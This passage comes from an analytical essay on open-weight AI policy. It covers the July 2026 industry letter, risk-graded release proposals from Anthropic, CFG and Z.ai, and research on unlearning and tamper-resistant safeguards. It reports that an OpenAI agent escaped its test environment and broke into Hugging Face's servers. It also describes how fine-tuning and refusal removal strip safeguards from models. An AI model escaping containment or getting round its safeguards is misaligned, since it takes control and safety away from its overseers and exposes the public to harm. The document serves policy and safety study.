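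The time available to prepare defences may already be short. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* described a lag of a year or two as the status quo. Alexander now puts it at about six months, and *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* gives an average of roughly three. A few months may be enough to repair important software, but it is not long enough to build defences against a new pandemic.

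Mowshowitz endorses Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers could let researchers examine a model's inner workings without publishing the weights. This would preserve some of the safety research that supporters of open weights value, but it would do little to help a firm that wants to own its model and run it privately.

As the earlier calculation shows, a leak becomes more likely as more groups hold the weights. If 50 vetted groups had them, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. At a 1% chance each, it would be about 39%. Mowshowitz warns against repeating Meta's experience with the first Llama, when the company gave download links to a selected group and the weights leaked anyway. Having researchers work on the developer's own machines is safer still, because they never receive a copy, but this is closer to a closed model than an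 open one.

### Where opponents disagree

Supporters of open release without special limits rarely dispute that released weights cannot be recalled or that people remove safeguards. Most reject the premise that some abilities are too dangerous to release. They may think defenders gain more than attackers, or that AI will not become dangerous enough for the question to matter. Mowshowitz believes the second view is common and wishes the people who hold it would say so openly. He quotes Ethan Mollick, who similarly thinks that most people who discuss open weights do not share AI labs' expectations about future abilities.

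Others accept the danger but doubt that withholding a model would reduce it when an equally capable one is already public. Mowshowitz grants in his post about gpt-oss that matching an existing danger doesn't make things much worse. His argument is therefore much stronger against the first developer to publish a model with a given ability than against later ones.

Supporters of rules graded by risk can accept all five steps but deny an unstated further claim, that nobody can reliably tell dangerous models from harmless ones or hold the dangerous ones back. Under Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, developers would release capable models only at times and in ways that address the risks. Mowshowitz, the best-known proponent of the case against a middle ground, calls this position "entirely reasonable", which puts him close on policy to people who are trying to build one. They differ from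 him mainly in how often they expect a capable model to pass the test.

Researchers who work on tamper-resistant safeguards deny that removal must always be easy. Their success would help the most, because developers could then publish capable models without having to control who receives them.

Alexander accepts most of the argument but disagrees about when to act. He says nobody can permanently protect open models against misuse, and he doubts they are sustainable in the long term. Still, he would wait for the first small disaster. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that even an attack that killed two people would push governments into banning everything. He expects criminal hacking to provoke the same response well before it threatens civilisation. Campaigning for a ban now, in his view, would use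 up political goodwill and fail anyway.

He acknowledges this plan's main weakness. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack may become possible before any small one happens.

Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters first, unless the danger arrives suddenly, but is less confident that people will respond to them. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Alexander sees the aftermath as evidence that the public reacts strongly once something has happened, while Mowshowitz concluded from it that little will change until people get hurt.

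## The case for open release without special limits

Opponents of special limits on open models argue that open release does more good than harm even if users remove the safeguards, and that limits would mostly burden people who obey them. The best-known statement of this position is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that NVIDIA and 24 other organisations published on 24 July 2026.

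### The July letter

About a week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the American government's response. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

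Small companies were the first to object to a ban on Chinese open models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association published a letter from 179 startups, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). The signatories warned that a ban would put many of them out of business. Nearly half of the startups the association surveyed had built their products directly on these models. The association is campaigning against a ban, so it is not a neutral pollster, but its finding is plausible because the models are much cheaper.

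The larger letter followed two days later. Its first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, but OpenAI and Google signed within days. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that broad access might well help attackers more than defenders.

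The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect and because relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

The letter's signatories oppose "premature restrictions", but they don't ask for an unconditional right to publish and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Governments treat many new products this way, but they can usually order a dangerous one off the market. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but don't explain how a government should respond to harm it discovers afterwards. They also discuss cyberattacks but not biological weapons, against which defenders have no equivalent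 of a quick software patch.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes their interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI but doesn't want to depend on one supplier. Free models from Meta make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that can't afford to train a large model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for their part, were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depended on customers paying for closed models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

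Companies that signed the letter could still attach their own conditions to the models they released. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, then the most capable American open model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Meta gave the model extra safety training because it would have to work without outside filters. The licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement to deploy the model. Lambert expects many users to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

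### Outside scrutiny and defence

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test changes that a closed developer would not allow. Arditi and colleagues needed this access for their research on refusal, which helped scientists understand why refusals are fragile. It also made refusals easier for others to remove.

Supporters often compare open release with open-source software, where public code has let outsiders find and repair flaws quickly. The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for repairing them, since corrections don't reach old copies of a model. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that companies rushing to write code with AI may fill their private software with flaws that only they can fix, while attackers use AI to find those flaws from outside. This is a good argument for publishing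 a program's code, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the weights of a model that can attack that program.

A better example of open models helping defenders is Hugging Face's response when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. The company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Its staff had to submit real attack commands, and the models refused because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own machines, so none of the sensitive data left the company. Uren recounts that the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days such work usually takes. The Next Web reports that Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with this incident as its founding story.

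A closed developer could have helped if it had been able to confirm Hugging Face's identity quickly, so the episode is evidence against clumsy refusals as well as for open weights. But vetting takes time and always leaves someone out. The programmer who blogs as antirez points out that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could otherwise find when they are outside the special access programmes, while well-resourced attackers can train open models to find bugs.

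It is harder to say whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) makes the most detailed case that they do. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before they release it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it chooses. Saxe notes that AI has been able to write persuasive scam messages for a few years without transforming crime.

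This leaves out the unskilled attacker, who could not break into much before and gains the most from a model that explains every step. Saxe also acknowledges that attackers can make open models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and training the models further. His first recommendation is to make strong hacking skills widely available in closed models, with monitoring and rapid response. He also wants American companies to release open weights more aggressively, but much of his argument would support a monitored service as well.

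### Control, competition and supply

Some benefits of open weights have little to do with safety. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending patient or client records to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among legitimate professional uses. Customers who use an open model through a hosting company give up much of this privacy, although they can switch hosts and keep the same model.

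Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom a commercial supplier might never serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. These examples are good reasons to protect small open models. They have less bearing on whether to release a model that can find new flaws in a web browser, and most proposed limits are about models of that kind.

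Competition matters more at the top of the market. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the top closed model on a leading index and cost 60% as much. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models limit what closed developers can charge, even if they don't win many of those developers' customers. Supporters also see a political benefit in having several independent sources of a technology that many institutions may come to rely on.

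Open weights spread control over models but not over the machines that run them. Lambert wrote in November that because chips were so scarce, hosts of open models also charged high margins, and prices had fallen less than one would expect for a product anyone can copy. He thinks the large closed companies will win if that continues.

Customers also want models that nobody can switch off. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline under a US government order. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web. A week later Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, warned that the government might restrict open models next. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, GLM-5.2 was roughly equal to the best closed models for mainstream programming and six times cheaper,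 and another advantage was that no government order could turn it off.

Mowshowitz considers this same property dangerous. Once the weights are public, no policy can protect a company from losing access to its model without giving criminals the same protection.

The protection also covers only models that people already have. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open models. In the United States, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects much of the company's funding for open models to end. An old model will keep working, but a business that needs a current one still depends on a few developers and their governments.

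### What one country's limits can achieve

If other countries keep publishing open models, an American limit may put American developers at a disadvantage without making dangerous models scarce. By Lambert's count, without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one in October 2026. A rule against using Chinese models would restrict law-abiding companies, and even Amodei agrees that it would not stop bad actors. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's hacking skills from malicious users.

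This argument is strong for abilities that are already public, but weaker for the next generation of models. Only a handful of companies, most of them in China, can train the leading open models. Uren himself doubts that the Chinese government will let them keep publishing models that anyone could use to cause chaos, and suspects that the "golden age" of open releases is ending. Whether American limits are futile therefore depends on Chinese policy, which could change.

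Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox* and argues that restricting open weights could increase the danger. Only 30 countries have public cloud centers with the specialized chips that AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to have a capable model under their own control. If rich countries restrict them without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, without oversight.

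His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But both cases involve products that people could already get. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, unofficial sellers have nothing to copy unless someone steals the weights.

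Gomes then argues that restriction misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of both an open model and a closed OpenAI model. For the closed model, they needed as few as ten examples and less than $0.20 of training through OpenAI's own service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights deals with only one route to the problem.

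The experiment does show that a closed model isn't safe merely because it is closed, but open and closed models still aren't equivalent. The researchers could alter OpenAI's model only because OpenAI sold them fine-tuning access, and the company kept control of the altered model. Developers have no such control over downloaded copies. A closed developer can also withhold fine-tuning from its most dangerous models while still selling it for others.

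Gomes only partly supports the case for no special limits. He accepts that the benefits of open weights are "inseparable" from the risks, and proposes controls built into chips, legal liability, and an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors. He objects to restricting access without putting anything else in its place.

### Lambert and the cyber-risk debate

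In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking skills, and some commentators warned of the danger if an open model matched it. Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He objected to turning a specific worry about hacking into a general case against open models.

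Lambert gave two practical reasons for calm. The first was that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, a delay he called "a total blessing" because it left time to prepare. The second was that a model as large as Mythos would be too expensive for most troublemakers to run. He guessed that it would take about 100 top-end chips at roughly $10,000 a day.

Both reasons soon looked weaker. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model released in February. Lambert himself judged that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos in August, four months after his essay. Two weeks later, Abliteration was selling access to an altered version, so an attacker no longer had to rent the chips.

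Lambert still thought events were proving him right. In early October he wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world "would have been more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. He argued that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and the predicted disaster had not happened.

A month was a short test, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover a break-in late. Later in October, researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier post but admitted he was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He still expected well-funded companies to adopt open models faster than attackers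 would, and guessed, with little confidence, that closed models were finding most of the flaws.

By mid-November he considered a major hack using a popular Chinese open model "a matter of when, not if". He still supported open release. He feared that lawmakers would respond with sloppy rules, and that the resulting concentration of power and loss of safety research would be much harder to undo.

Others think open models distract from a more urgent danger. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to reliably keep even the leading closed models from escaping human control, so hobbyists would not be undoing a solution the big companies already have. If those companies do find one, he adds, their systems will have about six months to help people prepare before open models catch up. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises another letter, signed by 1,324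 employees of leading AI companies four days after the July letter. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, which is most advanced inside the closed companies.

This is a reason to worry about closed models first, but it has little bearing on misuse. Alexander worries more about people misusing open models than about those models taking over, and antirez thinks open models can't yet do the worst harm but are close to being able to.

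### Whether partial limits amount to a ban

Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) replies that the company merely wants to ban "everything that makes them good".

Masnick criticizes two of Amodei's proposals. The first is a crackdown on distillation, a technique that helps developers build good models cheaply. Masnick argues that the crackdown adds nothing to safety, because a test for dangerous abilities would detect them however the model had acquired them. The second is mandatory safety testing. He accepts that testing is important, but expects a legal requirement to become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

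The objection to the distillation proposal is persuasive on safety tests, though Amodei also has the separate aim of slowing China's progress. But Masnick weakens the claim that a crackdown on distillation would amount to a ban. He doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly, and Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated. If they are right, developers could keep making good open models without distillation.

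The cost of testing is a bigger problem for small firms than for a company that can train a model like Kimi K3. Amodei's proposal covers only sufficiently capable models, so the burden on small firms would depend largely on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether every fine-tuned version needed its own test.

A stronger argument than Masnick's is that a rule that treats open and closed models alike on paper could stop nearly every open release above some level of ability. A sensible test of an open model has to assume that users will remove its refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can monitor users and block requests. If open models failed, Mowshowitz would say that the test was working, while Masnick would probably see a ban that protects Anthropic from competition. They take opposite sides, but both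 doubt that there is much middle ground.

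## The case for rules graded by risk

Several groups nevertheless claim to have found a middle ground. They include Anthropic, a Brussels think tank, a conservative think tank in New York, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose model Abliteration altered. All of them would let developers release most open models freely but would hold back those that fail a test for dangerous abilities. They disagree about which models need a test, who judges the result and what happens when a model fails.

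### Amodei's statement of 27 July

When the July letter appeared without Anthropic's signature, some people accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for the army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open models may carry more of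 this risk than closed ones. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that risk, because the attackers he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead of a ban, he wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip and distillation measures mostly address his fear of China. He argues that Chinese companies can't make enough chips at home to overtake American developers, but that distillation still brings them within a few months of the lead. Of the three measures, testing matters most for the removal of safeguards, because it could stop a dangerous release before anyone downloads the weights.

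The statement does not define "sufficiently capable", but Anthropic had suggested a definition in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs

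6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line.

The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder reports that Amodei wants qualified outside testers to run them and a government agency to be able to block or pull a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. For an open model, only blocking its release would be of much use.

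Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Amodei himself says that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. A distilled model could therefore be excellent at hacking but go untested because its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This gives the crackdown on distillation a safety purpose after all. Masnick is right that a test would detect dangerous abilities however the model acquired them, but that helps only if the law requires the test.

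The revenue and spending floors would probably exempt a startup like Abliteration, which alters other companies' models. The exemption matters little if testers have already examined the original model with its refusals removed, but if they tested it only with its refusals intact, they would have missed the version that Abliteration sells.

Amodei agrees with much of the July letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he rejects the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. NVIDIA's text says outright that open models let a broad community of researchers develop safeguards, but says only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

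He also rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, as evidence that defence is slow.

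Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show a model's abilities, but someone would still have to judge whether attackers or defenders will make better use of the model once everyone has it.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that Amodei endorses harmless open models, although the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen then, but Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block such models. The question soon became practical, because by Lambert's estimate GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos in August.

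Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least to prevent biological attacks, because these would threaten China too. Shared interest is a weaker basis for cooperation against hacking, because governments also hack one another.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. But people without Anthropic's commercial interests also want a common test. An August article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce their models' foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

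### Tiers of release

Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, object that each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is safe to publish.

*Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek's R1, an open model that anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. The paper acknowledges that general tests don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but there was no common standard for checking this.

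The proposal has three "pillars". The first is research into safeguards that survive modification. The second is making society better able to withstand misuse, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen requests and by better protecting power grids against hackers. The third is a set of shared standards that tie the openness of a release to its risk.

Under these standards, most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it. The paper compares this to UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to volunteers' medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights.

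Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier. According to the paper, keeping them closed would leave most of the world without access to them, but may still be the safest course.

They give no numerical thresholds, but they want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting them, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity and, where necessary, classified information from security agencies. This will be difficult even within one field. They compare two American reports on biological misuse, from the National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help. But the National Academies studied specialised design tools and found less cause for urgency, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Regulators might therefore start restricting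 releases if they relied on RAND's report, but only keep watching if they relied on the National Academies' report.

### A framework from a Chinese developer

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a more detailed scheme, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It applies only to open models close to the leading edge. Developers would consider what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how much harm society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for deciding this and calls it a "holistic judgment".

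Rules graded by risk set a stricter threshold for open models than for closed ones. A developer can judge a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place, but has to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning.

The result puts each model in one of three zones:

- Green means that the risk is acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously altered copies. The developer can publish the weights.
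- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by the sites that host the model. The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- Red means that the model has crossed a fixed limit for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

If a published model later turns out to be red, others have to limit the damage.

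Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not assign the model to a zone, but it would count as green under their scheme only if it were acceptable without its refusals, which is how Abliteration sells it.

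The scheme is voluntary, and the developer makes the decision. The paper calls for outside audits of any open model that surpasses the best closed ones, but nobody could force a developer to accept an auditor's advice. Still, a company whose business depends on publishing weights has agreed in writing that some weights should stay private.

### A bargain over competition law

The Manhattan Institute wants to use testing to get more American open models released. American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security without breaking competition law. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security problems.

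The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes to grant this protection on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes that regular releases would draw developers away from Chinese models.

The proposal depends on how much the companies want the protection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. If they are right that the companies have other motives, the companies may value the protection highly, and Congress could ask for a lot in return. But a company that would rather keep its models closed would have little reason to help them pass the evaluation. The terms would have to prevent such a company from keeping the protection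 while its models repeatedly fail.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What triggers a limit | Who decides | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ operations and a large developer bring a test, and a serious risk brings a limit | Outside testers and a government agency | The agency can block the release |
| CFG | A danger threshold, not yet set | Safety institutes set standards, and developers apply them | Vetted researchers only, or no release of weights |
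| Tse and colleagues | More danger than society can absorb, with safeguards removed | The developer | Restricted or staged release (yellow), or suspension (red) |
| Manhattan Institute | A failed evaluation, for companies that accept the safe harbor | Independent evaluators | The company has no duty to publish it |

Suppose a large American company trains an open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. With its refusals removed, the model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them, so it fails the cyber test. It still passes the biology test, because it gives someone trying to make a biological weapon no more help than existing tools do.

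Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could block the release because of the bad result in hacking, despite the good one in biology. The company might still offer the model as a closed service if it could show that monitoring and filters reduced the risk enough.

The CFG proposal would probably let vetted security researchers download the model, if it had enough scientific value, and let others use it in a sandbox. Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, the outcome depends on how badly the model failed. If it had crossed their red line for cyberattacks, the company would suspend the release. If it had shown only early warning signs, the company could give it to defenders first and consider publishing the weights later.

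The Manhattan Institute's bargain would not require the company to publish the model. But the bargain alone would not stop another company that never asked for the safe harbor from publishing an equally dangerous model.

### Is this a ban by another name?

People who doubt that a middle ground exists can object that each of these schemes either bans the release of models above the threshold or allows it with safeguards that people can remove.

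Supporters of graded rules can mostly avoid relying on such safeguards by testing models without them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the American developer Thinking Machines explains its approach to open releases, states that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model. The green zone rests on the same assumption. The yellow zone is more vulnerable to the objection, because a staged release can end with public weights. If the risk was tolerable only because of measures that users can remove, it stops being tolerable once the weights are public. A yellow model would have to become green before its developer published the weights, and Tse and colleagues should make that an explicit rule.

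The remaining objection is that the scheme is a ban, which is true for models above the threshold. Supporters first answer that few models are above it. Amodei favours exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and Tse and colleagues would cover only a narrow group near the leading edge. *Beyond the Binary* counts more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025, and nearly all of them would presumably be unaffected.

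Grading rules by risk is a good answer to people who fear for small open models, but it won't satisfy those who want open models to match the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "regulatory cliff", where a developer whose model passes an arbitrary size faces unclear legal duties that closed companies can meet more easily. The article proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost.

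Yet the article also accepts that the law could require outside evaluation and a documented release decision if necessary. Its author and Amodei therefore disagree largely about what to do when the evidence is unclear. In August 2025, before Mythos, the article relied on the judgement that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement is now much harder to defend for hacking.

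Second, supporters answer that a ban on a particular model could be temporary, because the threshold moves. Thinking Machines argues that a model too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough as defences improve. Until then, the company would widen access in steps, starting with defenders who use the model through a monitored service. Later it might let customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines, where it can still watch for misuse and close accounts.

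How long the restriction on a model lasts depends on whether defences keep up. Suppose that hacking ability and defences are scored on the same scale and both start at zero today. New models improve by two points a year and defences by one. A model finished a year from now would score two, and defences would catch up with it a year later. A model finished in five years would score ten, and its release would have to wait another five years. If new models improve by *g* points a year and defences by *r*, the wait for a model finished *s* years from now is *s*(*g*/*r* − 1) years. There is no wait if defences improve as fast as the models. If they improve more slowly, every model can eventually be released, but each new one has a longer wait than the last, and by then few people may want it.

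No such scale exists, and real defences improve in jumps. But the calculation shows why the answer is more convincing for hacking, where defenders can use a restricted model to speed up their repairs, than for biology, where defences take years. The developer of the imagined model, which failed only the cyber test, might delay publishing it for months. If a model failed only the biology test, the delay could be so long that its developer would never publish it.

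A careless competitor can also move the threshold. Mowshowitz raised this problem about OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also applies to Thinking Machines, which judged its model Inkling partly by comparison with existing open models, though it also tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the total risk from successive releases, but one developer's review will not help much if its competitors keep raising the baseline.

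Thinking Machines admits it has not yet worked out how to measure whether society is ready, or what evidence should stop a model from moving to the next stage. The other proposals don't provide a measure either. For now, whether society is judged ready depends heavily on who decides, and under the scheme from Z.ai and Concordia AI, the company that wants to publish the model decides.

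## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Graded rules would be easier to write if safeguards in the weights could survive attempts to remove them. Tse and colleagues list tamperability among the misuse risks of open models, and a safeguard that reliably resisted tampering would let developers publish some models that now belong in the yellow zone. Refusal training can't provide such a safeguard, because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers have instead tried to remove the knowledge from a finished model, make removed knowledge harder to restore, avoid teaching it, and lock the weights so that only approved machines can run them.

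### Measuring resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to restore an ability that a developer has blocked. That effort can be measured in training steps (each a single adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples), data, computing cost or skill. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that no attacker would spend a large share of the original training cost, because that money could instead train a model with no safeguards.

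How resistant a safeguard needs to be depends on who wants to remove it. If removal took an expert a month and $100,000, that would deter most individuals but not a government. But once the expert shared the altered model, anyone could use it without repeating the work.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance as the smallest number of retraining steps *t* for which *L*ₜ ≤ ε, where *L*ₜ is the model's average error on the blocked task after *t* steps and ε is the level of error that counts as success for the attacker. This number describes one particular attack. A guarantee would have to hold for the fastest attack available, but testers can only try the attacks they know.

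Researchers often test whether an ability has come back with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

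Researchers have to measure ordinary ability as well, since a developer could make any model perfectly resistant by overwriting it with random numbers.

Published results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common test, which its developers ran on 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering.

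### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model further using two collections of text, one on the topic the model should lose and one on everything it should keep. This training makes the model perform badly on the first collection, often by scrambling the internal activity that such text produces, while maintaining its performance on the second.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU, a common unlearning method, to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while its score on unrelated exam questions fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. But its biology score averaged 64.9% after a range of retraining attacks, so the method had given almost no lasting protection.

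Users can also undo unlearning by accident, just as they can undo refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning harder to undo by training the model against simulated attacks. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that has already been through some form of unlearning. It simulates an attacker who retrains the model for 64 steps, measures how much of the dangerous ability came back, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this 750 times with different attacks.

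The training has two goals, which the method combines into one quantity to make as small as possible:

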